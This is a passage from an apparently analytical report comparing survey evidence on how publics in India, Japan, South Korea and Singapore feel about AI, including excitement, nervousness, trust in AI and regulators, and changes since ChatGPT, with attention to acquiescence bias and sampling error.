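| Japan | 47 | 31 | +16 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 | +16 |
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | +3 |
| New Zealand | 40 | 65 | −25 |
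| Australia | 36 | 67 | −31 |

Indian respondents were 32 points more likely than Japanese respondents to be excited and also 32 points more likely to be nervous, so subtracting nervousness from excitement removes the gap between the two countries. If both samples were random, the margin of error on the difference between these net scores would be up to 7 points, so either country could have a modest lead. Singapore drops to the bottom of the four. All four remain far above Australia and New Zealand, so a general habit of agreeing can't explain why these Asian publics differ from those two.

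India's tie with Japan is also fairly recent. In 2023 the net scores were +8 in India and +28 in Japan, though the Japanese figure is too high if the survey asked respondents whether AI irritated them. A year before the tie, India's score was −1.

The formula assumes that *b* is the same for both statements, but it may differ. Someone who agrees to please an interviewer or a pollster may find it easier to claim excitement than nervousness, in which case the net score would still make Indian respondents look more positive about AI than they are.

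### Whether the mixed feelings are real

A more basic objection to net scores is that people can sincerely be both excited and nervous. Ipsos takes this view and calls the combination "the wonder and worry of AI". Ipsos (2025) also cites another of its surveys, in which most respondents said the world needs technology to solve its problems and most said technological progress was "destroying our lives". Those answers could come from people who are torn or from people who agree with whatever they read, and there is no way to tell which from the survey.

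Open questions are better evidence because they give respondents no statement to agree with. When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, some people volunteered both hope and fear. One South Korean expected a more enjoyable life but feared losing what makes us human. The national totals also suggest that Indian enthusiasm is more than a habit of agreeing. In India, 36% of answers expressed excitement or similar positive feelings, the highest share of the eight countries, and 9% expressed worry, the lowest. In South Korea, only 6% expressed excitement and 14% worry, while 38% mentioned the future and 19% usefulness. India is well ahead of South Korea on excitement, but behind it on net score. Politeness could still have influenced the Indian answers, and the Indian respondents were 70% male, with an average age of 30.

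If the mixed feelings are real, a net score loses important information. The score is zero when everybody is both excited and nervous, but also when nobody is either. The 2026 percentages put limits on how many people in India and Japan felt both and how many felt neither.

| Agreed that AI products make them... | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| excited and nervous | 42–63 | 0–31 |
| excited only | 16–37 | 16–47 |
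| nervous only | 0–21 | 0–31 |
| neither | 0–21 | 22–53 |

Whatever the exact figures, more people in India than in Japan agreed with both statements, and more in Japan agreed with neither. These two groups might want very different things from governments. People who are both excited and nervous may support rapid development as well as strict safety tests, while people who are neither may not have thought about the subject. Ipsos could settle the exact figures by publishing each person's answers to both questions.

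### What better questions would cost

The simplest remedy for acquiescence is to balance the statements. Of Ipsos's ten statements in 2023, only the one about nervousness was unfavourable to AI, so a readiness to agree made almost every result look more favourable. A pollster could show half the sample "AI products have more benefits than drawbacks" and the other half the reverse. Suppose 80% agree with the first version and 45% with the second. If a share *a* agree with anything and the rest answer sincerely, the two figures add up to 1 + *a*, so *a* is 25%. Among the sincere 75%, (80 − 25) / 75, or 73%, see more benefits than drawbacks.

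Splitting the sample makes this estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, each version has only 500, and the 25% would have a margin of error of more than 5 points. Reversed statements can also be clumsy, especially when they contain a negative. Both respondents and translators have to work out what it means to disagree that AI will not harm society.

Forced-choice questions, such as the Google study's question about being more excited or more concerned, give respondents no statement to agree with. But they also make ambivalent people take a side, and the wording of the two sides can be as loaded as any statement. Pollsters can add a middle answer, as Pew did, but then people who favor the middle of a scale can choose it out of habit.

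Anchoring vignettes help correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Before or after rating their own worry about AI, respondents rate how worried some imaginary people are. One might use a chatbot every day and never think about the risks, while another lies awake worrying that AI could escape control. If Japanese respondents call the second person "somewhat worried" and Indian respondents call the same person "extremely worried", the pollster can adjust both groups' self-ratings accordingly. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) tried this with a question about political influence in China and Mexico. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed after the researchers adjusted for the vignettes.

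Each vignette is an extra question to write, translate and pay for, and a survey usually needs several for each topic. The method also depends on people in every country understanding the imaginary characters in the same way and judging them by the standard they apply to themselves. That would be hard to achieve with a vignette about AI in India, where more than a third of adults in Pew's survey had heard nothing about AI.

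## Trust in AI, in companies and in governments to regulate it

Trust in AI differs more sharply among the four countries than excitement or nervousness does. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's study, 76% of Indian respondents were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 50% in Singapore, 44% in South Korea and 28% in Japan. Higher trust did not necessarily mean less concern about AI's risks. The Japanese were less concerned than people in almost any other country in the study, and Indians were about as concerned as Americans.

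### How the Melbourne study measures trust

The Melbourne researchers surveyed just over 1,000 people in each of 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. As KPMG explains, they defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, based on positive expectations of how it will work. A patient who acts on a chatbot's medical advice trusts it in this sense, because they could be harmed if the advice is wrong.

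The study measures trustworthiness, willingness to trust and acceptance separately. Trustworthiness is the respondent's judgement of a system's ability (whether it is accurate and helpful) and of its safety and ethics. Willingness to trust is whether they would rely on the system's output and share information with it. Acceptance is how far they approve of its use. Across all countries, 58% judged AI trustworthy, 46% were willing to trust it and 72% accepted it at least moderately. At least a quarter of respondents therefore accepted the use of AI without being willing to trust it.

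Each respondent answered most of these questions about one of four randomly assigned subjects: AI in general, generative AI such as chatbots, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, or AI that helps managers hire and promote staff. Each country's figure combines all four, so only about a quarter of the respondents behind India's 76% were asked about AI in general. Another quarter were asked about AI in medicine, the most trusted use in 42 of the 47 countries.

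The table gives the main results, with the United States for comparison. The first three rows are percentages and the rest are average scores.

| Melbourne study, 2024–25 | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 76 | 50 | 44 | 28 | 41 |
| Use AI tools at least every few months | 92 | 73 | 61 | 50 | 53 |
| Say AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 55 | 47 | 49 | 41 | 35 |
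| Trustworthiness of AI (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Acceptance of AI (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Concern about AI's risks (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Worry about AI (1 to 5) | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Japan's 28% was the second-lowest share in the study, ahead of only Finland. But the Japanese rated AI just as trustworthy as Americans did, and were slightly more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. They seem to have been reluctant to depend on AI or give it their data rather than convinced that it was bad. In Japan, 69% also said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as human oversight and independent checks, although this was the lowest share of any country.

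Some people also use AI without trusting it. In Japan, half of respondents used AI tools at least every few months. Subtracting the share who were willing to trust AI leaves at least 22% of respondents who used it but were not willing to trust it. The same calculation gives minimums of 23% in Singapore, 17% in South Korea and 16% in India. Ipsos drew the same lesson for companies from its 2026 survey, writing that "use does not equal trust".

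The Indian respondents were unusually well educated. According to KPMG, 87% had a university degree and 40% had a postgraduate degree, the highest postgraduate share in the study. Only about 130 had no degree, although the great majority of Indian adults don't have one. The researchers' check that differences between countries remain after controlling for education therefore relies on very few non-graduates in India.

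### Japan's worry and Ipsos's nervousness

In the Ipsos AI Monitor of 2026, Indians were the most nervous of the four publics about AI products, followed by Singaporeans, South Koreans and the Japanese. The Melbourne study found the reverse order for worry (last row of the table), with the Japanese the most worried and Indians the least. Its gaps between countries next to each other in the ranking are only 0.1 points and could be due to chance, but the 0.3-point gap between India and Japan probably is not.

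In the Melbourne study, 70% of Japanese respondents felt at least moderately worried about AI and 37% felt at least moderately excited. Only 31% of those Ipsos surveyed in Japan said that AI products made them nervous.

The form of the question probably explains much of this. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, so people's tendency to agree with statements could affect the answers. The Melbourne researchers reduced this problem by asking how worried people felt, from "not at all" to "extremely". The 70% may be partly due to their cut-off, which counts everyone who chose "moderately", the middle answer, as worried. But Japan also has the highest average score of the four, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. The uses of AI covered by the questions matter too. The averages for worry cover AI in general, in medicine and in hiring, but not chatbots, and someone who enjoys AI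 products may still fear having a computer judge their job application.

Japan's reputation as a country that hardly worries about AI therefore depends heavily on the Ipsos statement.

### Errors in press reports

Several news stories confused the study's measures. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* said that more than half of people were unwilling to trust AI. In the report, 35% were unwilling and another 19% were neither willing nor unwilling. The report calls this combined 54% "wary".

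Knowles (2025), in *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption*, incorrectly wrote that 58% of people considered AI untrustworthy, when 58% considered it trustworthy. Human Resources Online's *New global study reveals high public adoption of AI across 47 countries* ranked Singapore first in Asia for perceived trustworthiness, but India and China both scored higher.

Press reports also misstated the Indian figure. The news agency IANS (2025) reported that 76% of Indians were confident in using AI, but 76% was the share who trusted AI. The share who felt able to use AI tools effectively was 83%, according to KPMG's summary for India. Raj (2025), in *From trust to training! 10 things KPMG AI study reveals about India*, wrote that India led the world in trusting AI. Nigeria's share was higher, at 79%, though the 3-point gap is small enough to be chance.

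### Thirteen risks

The researchers asked how concerned people were about 13 possible negative outcomes. The percentages below are the share of respondents across all 47 countries who were at least moderately concerned.

| Possible outcome | Concerned |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 85 |
| Loss of human interaction and connection | 83 |
| Misinformation or disinformation | 82 |
| Deskilling and dependency | 82 |
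| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82 |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81 |
| Job loss | 80 |
| System failure | 79 |
| Human rights being undermined | 79 |
| Inaccurate outcomes | 77 |
| Disadvantage due to unequal access to AI | 76 |
| Environmental impact | 69 |
| Bias or unfair treatment | 68 |

None of the 13 is worded as a catastrophic risk. Neither "manipulation or harmful use" nor "system failure" suggests harm on that scale, though the first could include a terrorist designing a virus with AI and the second could include the collapse of a power grid. Many respondents were answering about hospital or recruitment software, so they were even less likely to think of such cases. The study has no item on losing control of AI or on extinction.

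Countries differed much less in concern about AI's risks than in trust. People in emerging economies were far more trusting than those in advanced ones, but the shares concerned about the risks were almost identical (78% and 79%). Among the four countries, average concern in India, Singapore and South Korea differed by no more than 0.1 points, although willingness to trust ranged from 44% to 76%.

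### Trust in governments to regulate AI

In spring 2025, Ipsos and Pew both asked about trust in AI regulation. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the highest share in the Ipsos survey. The survey average was 54%, and the United States came last with 31%. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians trusted India to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in Pew's survey. The table gives the percentage who trusted each regulator.

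| Regulator and survey, 2025 | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own government, Ipsos | 65 | 81 | 46 | 32 |
| Own country, Pew | 89 | Not surveyed | 55 | 41 |
| United States, Pew | 64 | Not surveyed | 58 | 41 |
| European Union, Pew | 44 | Not surveyed | 53 | 43 |
| China, Pew | 27 | Not surveyed | 21 | 7 |

Pew found more trust in respondents' own countries to regulate AI than Ipsos did, by 9 points in both Japan and South Korea and by 24 points in India. Wording explains part of the gap, since Ipsos asked about the government while Pew's interviewers named the country. Indians who dislike the current government may still hesitate to tell an interviewer at their door that they don't trust India. Pew also counted people who had only "some" trust, but that explains little of the gap in India, where 71% had "a lot". In Japan, 7% had a lot of trust in their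 own country and 34% had some.

Trust was low in Japan partly because many respondents were undecided. When Pew asked whether they trusted Japan to regulate AI, 21% were not sure and 39% distrusted it, about as many as trusted it. For the European Union, 37% were not sure.

South Koreans trusted the United States to regulate AI slightly more than they trusted South Korea, though the 3-point difference is too small to mean much. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The fieldwork for the Ipsos, Pew and Melbourne surveys took place wholly or partly between those events, so their figures may understate how much South Koreans trust the state in calmer times.

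### Companies, current law and demand for new rules

Singaporeans trust companies less than the government on AI. In Ipsos's 2026 AI Monitor, 52% of Singaporeans trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, whereas 81% had trusted the government to regulate AI a year earlier. The figures for companies were 74% in India, 36% in South Korea and 30% in Japan.

A survey by the consultancy EY (2026) also suggests that Singaporeans are wary of companies. In Singapore, 71% were concerned about organisations failing to hold themselves accountable when they misuse AI, compared with 59% worldwide, and 76% worried about hackers breaking into AI systems, compared with 66% worldwide. Singaporeans may be comfortable with AI partly because they expect the state to hold companies accountable.

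The Melbourne researchers asked more broadly about confidence in institutions "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". More than 90% of Indians had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies such as Google and OpenAI. Most Singaporeans and Indians also had confidence in their governments, while at least half of the Japanese had little or none in theirs. These answers concern a government's own use of AI, for instance to decide who gets a benefit. A citizen might trust officials to regulate companies without wanting them to run such systems.

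Trust in particular AI brands can also grow while general trust stays low, since a Japanese user can be happy with ChatGPT but unwilling to rely on AI to choose a medical treatment. The *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), by the American polling company Morning Consult, calls Japan "a case study in AI trust takeoff". Trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen over the year in nearly every country it tracked, and the net trust score averaged about +50 in Asia.

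On current law, the Melbourne researchers combined four statements, such as that AI has adequate regulation and that existing law helps to ensure its safe use. Their results, in percentages, were:

| Current rules and safeguards are sufficient | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 73 | 52 | 37 | 23 |
| Neutral | 13 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| Disagree | 14 | 25 | 38 | 50 |

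India ranked first of the 47 countries, and Japan shared last place with Finland and New Zealand. In India, 48% of respondents agreed that AI needs regulation, compared with between 57% and 86% in every other country, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. A majority of Indians said there was already too much regulation of AI.

KPMG reports that 87% of Indians in the same survey wanted laws and other action against misinformation made with AI, so opposition to regulation in general doesn't mean that Indians want AI left alone. Far more Indians supported rules when the question named a harm. Someone who thinks existing law is sufficient may also reject "regulation" because the word suggests extra paperwork or permits. None of these questions mentioned testing powerful AI systems for dangerous abilities, so the answers don't show whether Indians would support such tests.

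Only 48% of Indian respondents agreed that regulation was needed, so they evidently did not agree with every statement. A habit of agreeing with survey statements is therefore a less complete explanation for why 73% thought current rules were sufficient.

### Does trust in regulators lower worry?

People who believe a competent regulator is watching AI companies may feel they don't need to worry. If so, high trust would help explain why concern is low in some Asian countries, and a scandal that destroyed that trust would raise concern.

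The Melbourne study offers some support. It used answers from all 47 countries to model what predicts trust in AI. The strongest predictor by far was faith in institutions, which combines the belief that current safeguards are sufficient with confidence in companies, governments and other organisations. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for concern about risks. If these coefficients are standardised in the usual way, two people who differ by one standard deviation in faith in institutions, but are otherwise alike, would differ by 0.62 standard deviations in trust in AI.

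The 0.62 probably overstates the causal effect. One of the four statements about safeguards was that there were enough of them "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI. Feeling comfortable with AI is almost the same as trusting it, so the predictor partly measures the outcome. The model also pools all the countries, and respondents who rate everything highly would strengthen the link even if they had no particular view of regulators. The model explains only trust in AI, and KPMG gives no estimate of how much faith in institutions reduces worry about AI.

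In Pew's survey (Poushter et al.), South Koreans who were mainly concerned about AI were less likely to trust their country to regulate it than those who were mainly excited (40% compared with 66%). The same was true in Japan (32% compared with 52%). There was no significant difference in India, perhaps because nearly everyone there expressed trust.

These figures can be used to calculate the share of people who were mainly concerned, both among those who trusted their country and among everyone else. In South Korea, 16% of adults were mainly concerned, and 40% of that group trusted their country, so 6.4% of all adults were both concerned and trusting (0.16 × 0.40). Since 55% of all adults trusted their country, 12% of trusting adults were concerned (6.4 / 55). The same method gives the rest of the table.

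| Mainly concerned about AI | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Among people who trust their country to regulate it | 12% | 22% |
| Among everyone else | 21% | 32% |
| Among all adults | 16% | 28% |

In both countries, people who trusted their country to regulate AI were 9 or 10 points less likely to be mainly concerned about it than people who did not. But even among South Koreans who lacked that trust, the share who were mainly concerned was well below the international median of 34%. Trust in the regulator therefore can't be the main reason for South Korea's low concern.

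Trust might explain more of the gap in concern between Japan and India. If trust lowers concern, and Japanese trust rose from 41% to India's 89%, the share of Japanese adults who are mainly concerned would fall from 28% to 23% (0.89 × 22 plus 0.11 × 32), about halfway to India's 19%. This estimate is generous because the effect could also run the other way, with people who are excited about AI for other reasons assuming that somebody competent is in charge of it.

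### Does trust in AI regulation just repeat trust in government?

Most people know little about how their country regulates AI, so when they are asked whether they trust their country to regulate it, they may be reporting how they feel about their government or country in general.

The clearest evidence of this comes from India, where 89% of adults in Pew's survey trusted their country to regulate AI but only 46% said they had heard or read anything about AI. At least 43% of Indian adults therefore expressed trust in the regulation of a technology they had not reported hearing of, so they can hardly have been judging AI policy. If only people with "a lot" of trust are counted, the figure is at least 25%.

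Better-informed respondents show the same pattern. In the Melbourne study, 41% of the mostly graduate Indian sample knew of a law or policy on AI in their country, while 73% thought the safeguards were sufficient. At least roughly 32% therefore judged the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any such law or policy. In Singapore, where 24% knew of one, the minimum is about 28%. These people may have assumed that the authorities were handling the matter.

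Trust in foreign and domestic regulators seems to follow diplomacy and party politics more closely than the content of AI laws. The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, and across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, more people trusted it to regulate AI than trusted the United States. But trust in the United States was 20 points higher than trust in the EU among Indians, and 5 points higher among South Koreans. Only 7% of Japanese people trusted China. Poushter and colleagues found that people with a favourable view of a foreign power were generally more likely to trust it to regulate AI, and that in most countries supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their own country to do so.

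General trust in government follows a similar order in the four countries. In recent years the Edelman Trust Barometer, a yearly online survey by an American public relations firm, has found high trust in government in India and Singapore and low trust in South Korea and Japan. Indians were also far more likely than the Japanese to tell Ipsos that they trusted other people not to discriminate, a difference unrelated to regulation or technology.

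Three different questions about AI produced nearly the same results in each country. The share of people willing to trust AI systems was 76% in India, 50% in Singapore, 44% in South Korea and 28% in Japan. In the same order, 73%, 52%, 37% and 23% thought current rules were sufficient, and 74%, 52%, 36% and 30% trusted companies with their data. A different pollster asked the question about companies more than a year later. Such close agreement would be surprising if people were judging machines, laws and companies on their separate merits, but a general readiness to trust, or to give favourable answers, would easily produce it.

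But general trust can't explain everything, because more Singaporeans trusted their government (81%) than companies (52%), and more Indians trusted India (89%) than China (27%). General trust could also lower worry, in which case both explanations would be partly right. People who trust the state might worry less about AI for the same reason that they worry less about food safety or banks. On the evidence here, general trust explains most of the four countries' ranking on trust in regulation, while trust in regulators has at most a modest effect on worry.

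A pollster could separate trust in AI regulation from general trust in government regulation by asking the same people how far they trust the government to regulate medicines, banks and AI. If trust in AI regulation still predicted worry about AI after controlling for the other answers, general trust would not fully explain the link. A better test would be an experiment in which half the sample read a short description of the country's AI rules before saying how worried they were, and the other half did not.

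### Why people can trust AI and still think it dangerous

Under the Melbourne researchers' definition, trust involves accepting a risk, so people can trust AI and still worry about it. In India, 76% of respondents were willing to trust AI and 78% were concerned about its negative outcomes, so at least 54% were both. Concern about AI's risks was also only weakly related to trust in the researchers' model (a coefficient of −0.08).

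Average concern also differed little between the countries with the most and the least faith in their safeguards. The six with the most (India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt) had an average concern score of 3.25 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.47 for the seven with the least (New Zealand, Canada, Finland, Sweden, Australia, Ireland and the United States). Japan had barely more faith in its safeguards than those seven but was less concerned than any of them.

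People can trust a regulator and still think that what it regulates is very dangerous. They want nuclear power stations to have a strict inspector because a meltdown would be terrible, and those who trust the inspector don't think radiation is harmless. Saying that the government will regulate AI responsibly is a prediction about the government, which leaves open how likely it is to fail and how bad the consequences would be.

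The Google study shows that a trusting public can also take extinction seriously, as 57% of respondents in Singapore thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity by 2050. If both surveys described the same people, at least 38% of Singaporeans would hold that view and also trust their government to regulate AI. This overlap is hypothetical because the samples were different, but only a very large error in one of the surveys would remove it.

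Trust in a national government to regulate AI is least informative about dangers that cross borders, because people can trust their government without believing it could stop a disaster that began abroad. Companies in the United States and China build the most powerful AI systems, and a system that escaped control there could harm people in Mumbai or Osaka whatever their own governments had done. The public seems to see the need for international rules. In each of the 47 countries in the Melbourne study, between 60% and 86% of respondents supported international laws on AI, and in most countries these were the most popular form of regulation.

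## What changed after ChatGPT

In late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 20% of Japanese respondents and 32% of South Koreans told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous. By spring 2026, the shares were 31% and 40%. Nervousness in South Korea had jumped by June 2023 and then fell slightly, while in Japan it rose slightly in every survey.

Of the main surveys, only those by Ipsos and the University of Melbourne can show how opinion changed after ChatGPT appeared, because they used the same questions before and after.

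### Five rounds of the Ipsos survey

Ipsos ran the first round of its AI survey between 19 November and 3 December 2021, according to its *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development*. It ran the second in May and June 2023 and has repeated the survey every spring since. The table shows the percentage of respondents who agreed with three statements about products and services that use AI. The early figures come from Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) and *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023). Ipsos added Singapore and the statement about excitement in 2023.

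| | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More benefits than drawbacks* | | | | | |
| Japan | 42 | 52 | 48 | 48 | 50 |
| South Korea | 62 | 66 | 66 | 67 | 67 |
| Singapore | – | 64 | 66 | 73 | 68 |
| *Make me excited* | | | | | |
| Japan | – | 51 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
| South Korea | – | 76 | 73 | 69 | 74 |
| Singapore | – | 65 | 64 | 67 | 61 |
| *Make me nervous* | | | | | |
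| Japan | 20 | 23 | 25 | 29 | 31 |
| South Korea | 32 | 44 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Singapore | – | 53 | 56 | 58 | 58 |

Although nervousness rose, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI was also higher in 2026 than in late 2021, by 8 percentage points in Japan and 5 in South Korea.

### Which changes are larger than chance

Ipsos draws a new sample each year, so results would move a little even if nobody changed their mind. For two random samples of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the margin of error on the change is

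margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂)

Nervousness about AI in South Korea rose from 32% to 44%. Assuming about 500 interviews each time, the standard error of that change is 3.05 points and the 95% margin of error is 6.0 points, half the size of the change. For Japan, Adgully's *AI has more benefits than drawbacks believe 71% urban Indians* reports a first sample of about 1,000, which gives margins of around 4 points for changes between surveys.

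If the samples stayed at about 1,000 in Japan and 500 in South Korea and Singapore, five of the 31 changes from one round to the next exceed their margins:

| Change | Points | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, nervous, late 2021 to 2023 | +12 | 6.0 |
| Japan, more benefits, late 2021 to 2023 | +10 | 4.4 |
| Singapore, more benefits, 2024 to 2025 | +7 | 5.7 |
| Singapore, excited, 2025 to 2026 | −6 | 5.9 |
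| Japan, nervous, 2024 to 2025 | +4 | 3.9 |

Some of the five changes may not be real. In 31 comparisons, one or two would exceed a 95% margin by chance alone. The last two changes are also so close to the margin that rounding could affect whether they exceed it. Ipsos (2024) suggests wider margins for its online samples, of ±3.5 points for 1,000 people and ±5 points for 500. For a difference between two years, these become about 5 points in Japan and 7 in the other two countries. Only South Korea's rise in nervousness and Japan's rise on benefits clearly exceed these wider margins.

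However, comparing one year at a time can miss a slow trend. Nervousness in Japan rose four times in a row, by no more than 4 points each time, but the total rise of 11 points is far outside either margin. Singapore's rise from 53% to 58% is not far outside either margin, and neither is its net change on benefits or excitement since 2023. Excitement in South Korea fell by 7 points over two years and then recovered most of the loss.

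### Did most of the rise come before mid-2023?

Ipsos wrote in 2025 that nervousness about AI had been mostly flat from year to year but was still well above the level in its 2022 report, which predated ChatGPT. By that account, most of the increase came between the first two survey rounds.

The published averages cover a different set of countries each year, so the averages here use only the 25 countries that took part in all four rounds from late 2021 to 2025. In those countries, average nervousness about AI rose from 39.6% to 51.0%, dipped to 49.6%, then rose to 52.1%. About nine-tenths of the total rise had happened by June 2023.

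South Korea fits this pattern, since its whole increase came in the first interval. Japan is an exception, with only 3 points of its 11-point increase coming by June 2023. The 2023 figure may be too low if the survey used the word *iraira* (irritated), but even ignoring that figure, the Japanese share had risen by only 5 points by spring 2024, and it rose by another 6 in the next two years.

Singapore has no result from before ChatGPT, so its increase could have begun at any time.

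The early jump may not be due to ChatGPT, because the first interval began a year before its release. Ipsos also changed the statements listed with the one on nervousness, adding "make me excited" among others. Respondents who have just been asked about excitement may find it easier to admit to nervousness.

Another reason for caution about South Korea is that, between late 2021 and 2023, South Koreans became more likely to agree with every statement Ipsos repeated. So did the Japanese. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with Ipsos's own estimates for the average country.

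| Statement | Japan | South Korea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | +2 | +4 | +3 |
| I know which types of products use AI | +6 | +8 | +1 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | +10 | +4 | +3 |
| I trust companies that use AI as much as others | +5 | +9 | +3 |
| AI has profoundly changed my daily life | +6 | +11 | +1 |
| AI will profoundly change my daily life | +12 | +6 | +7 |
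| AI products make me nervous | +3 | +12 | +12 |

In South Korea, agreement with the other six statements rose by an average of 7 points. If that was a general shift in how people answered, it could account for more than half of the 12-point rise in nervousness. But the 7-point rise could also reflect real changes in opinion, since people who had just started using chatbots might well feel that AI had changed their lives. In Japan, nervousness rose less than agreement with most of the other statements. In the average country, the rise in nervousness stands out much more clearly from the changes in the other answers, so a general shift in answering can't explain the worldwide rise.

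Averages also need care because sources report different figures. Stanford HAI reports that the average share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but Ipsos reports 56% for 2025. Stanford HAI had extra data from China, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, adding one country to 30 would have raised the average by less than 2 points.

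### India's jump between 2024 and 2025

The largest recent change in the four countries is in India, where the share who told Ipsos they were nervous rose by 14 points in a year, from 51% to 65%. (Ipsos's Indian press release gave 66%, presumably because of rounding.)

With about 2,200 interviews each year, the margin of error on this change is 3 points, or perhaps 4 after allowing for the clustering of face-to-face interviews, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The choice of starting year matters more, because Indian nervousness had been 58% in 2023 and half of the rise only reversed the previous year's fall.

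Some of the rest came from people who had previously given no opinion. The table divides answers on nervousness into agree, disagree and no opinion. For 2025, the no-opinion figure is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| AI products make me nervous | Agree, 2024 | Disagree, 2024 | No opinion, 2024 | Agree, 2025 | Disagree, 2025 | No opinion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 51 | 31 | 18 | 65 | 25 | 10 |
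| Japan | 25 | 54 | 21 | 29 | 54 | 17 |
| South Korea | 40 | 55 | 5 | 40 | 56 | 4 |
| Singapore | 56 | 35 | 9 | 58 | 38 | 4 |

In India, the share of people who said they were nervous about AI rose 14 points, from 51% to 65%, while the share who disagreed fell 6 points and the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 10%. Among people who gave an opinion, nervousness rose 10 points, from 62% to 72%. In Japan, the share who said they were not nervous didn't change, and the whole increase in nervousness that year matched a fall in the share without an opinion. Singapore's 2-point rise disappears when people without an opinion are left out.

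By the same calculation, excitement among Indians with an opinion fell from 76% to 71%, although the overall figure rose from 63% to 65%. The share of Indians with an opinion who saw more benefits than drawbacks also fell, from 76% to 74%. Indian opinion thus became somewhat less favourable to AI in a year when all the published percentages for agreement rose.

It is unclear why more Indians gave an opinion. More of them may have heard of AI by then, or interviewers may have pressed harder for an answer.

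Even so, 94% of Indians in the Melbourne study expected benefits from AI, 86% had seen or experienced some, and only 22% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, according to KPMG. That study surveyed a much more educated Indian sample between these two Ipsos rounds. In 2026, 63% of Indians in the Ipsos survey were nervous about AI, but by then the sample covered only affluent Indians online, so it is unclear whether the 2025 rise lasted.

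### The Melbourne comparison with 2022

The Melbourne series has a better baseline for judging what followed ChatGPT. DigiconAsia reports that the researchers surveyed 17,193 people in September and October 2022, within about three months before ChatGPT's release, with just over 1,000 in each of 17 countries. University of Queensland and KPMG's *Trust in artificial intelligence* (2023) lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India among them. The researchers surveyed the same 17 countries again for the 47-country study of 2024–25.

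Across the 17 countries, people became less trusting of AI systems and more worried about them. KPMG reports that organisations and employees used AI more over the same period.

This fits the Ipsos survey, in which average nervousness barely moved between mid-2023 and spring 2025. If worry in the Melbourne study followed a similar course, most of its increase must have come in the first months after ChatGPT appeared. This is only a reasonable guess, because the two surveys asked different questions in partly different countries.

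The 17-country average has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point on a change, but it is a poor guide to India. The researchers chose the countries partly for their leadership in AI and their readiness for it, and 13 of the 17 have advanced economies. If worry rose by 10 points in each of those 13 and not at all in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, the average would rise by almost 8 points. In a single country, with about 1,000 interviews per round, a change has to exceed roughly 4 points to be unlikely to result from chance.

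### Did worry rise because people used AI more?

AI use and worry about AI both rose after 2022, and the rise in use may have caused the rise in worry. Someone who starts using a chatbot might discover how often it is wrong, or how much of their own job it can do.

Neither series can test this directly, because each round uses a new sample. When the share of nervous Japanese rose from 25% to 29%, perhaps 4 people in every 100 became nervous and nobody stopped being nervous, or perhaps 14 became nervous and 10 stopped. The survey results would be the same either way, and they can't show whether the people who became nervous were the ones who had started using AI. To find out, a pollster would have to interview the same people repeatedly, which costs more and gets harder each year as people drop out.

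Comparing countries gives some indirect evidence of how AI use and nervousness are related. Ipsos has no question on use that goes back to 2021, but the statement that AI products have "profoundly changed my daily life" in the past three to five years comes close. In Japan, agreement rose from 30% in late 2021 to 36% in 2023 and 43% in 2024, and nervousness rose too. In South Korea, agreement went from 62% to 73% and then 71%, and nervousness also rose and then dipped. In India, agreement at first fell by 4 points between late 2021 and 2023 while nervousness rose by 5, although Ipsos had also switched from an entirely online sample to a mostly face-to-face one.

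Among the 25 countries in both of the first two rounds, changes in nervousness were almost unrelated to changes in felt impact (correlation 0.13). In Italy, nervousness rose by 24 points and felt impact by only 3. In France, nervousness rose by 20 points and felt impact did not rise. Sampling error in both measures would make any real link look weaker, but these are large rises in nervousness for countries where so few people noticed a change in their lives.

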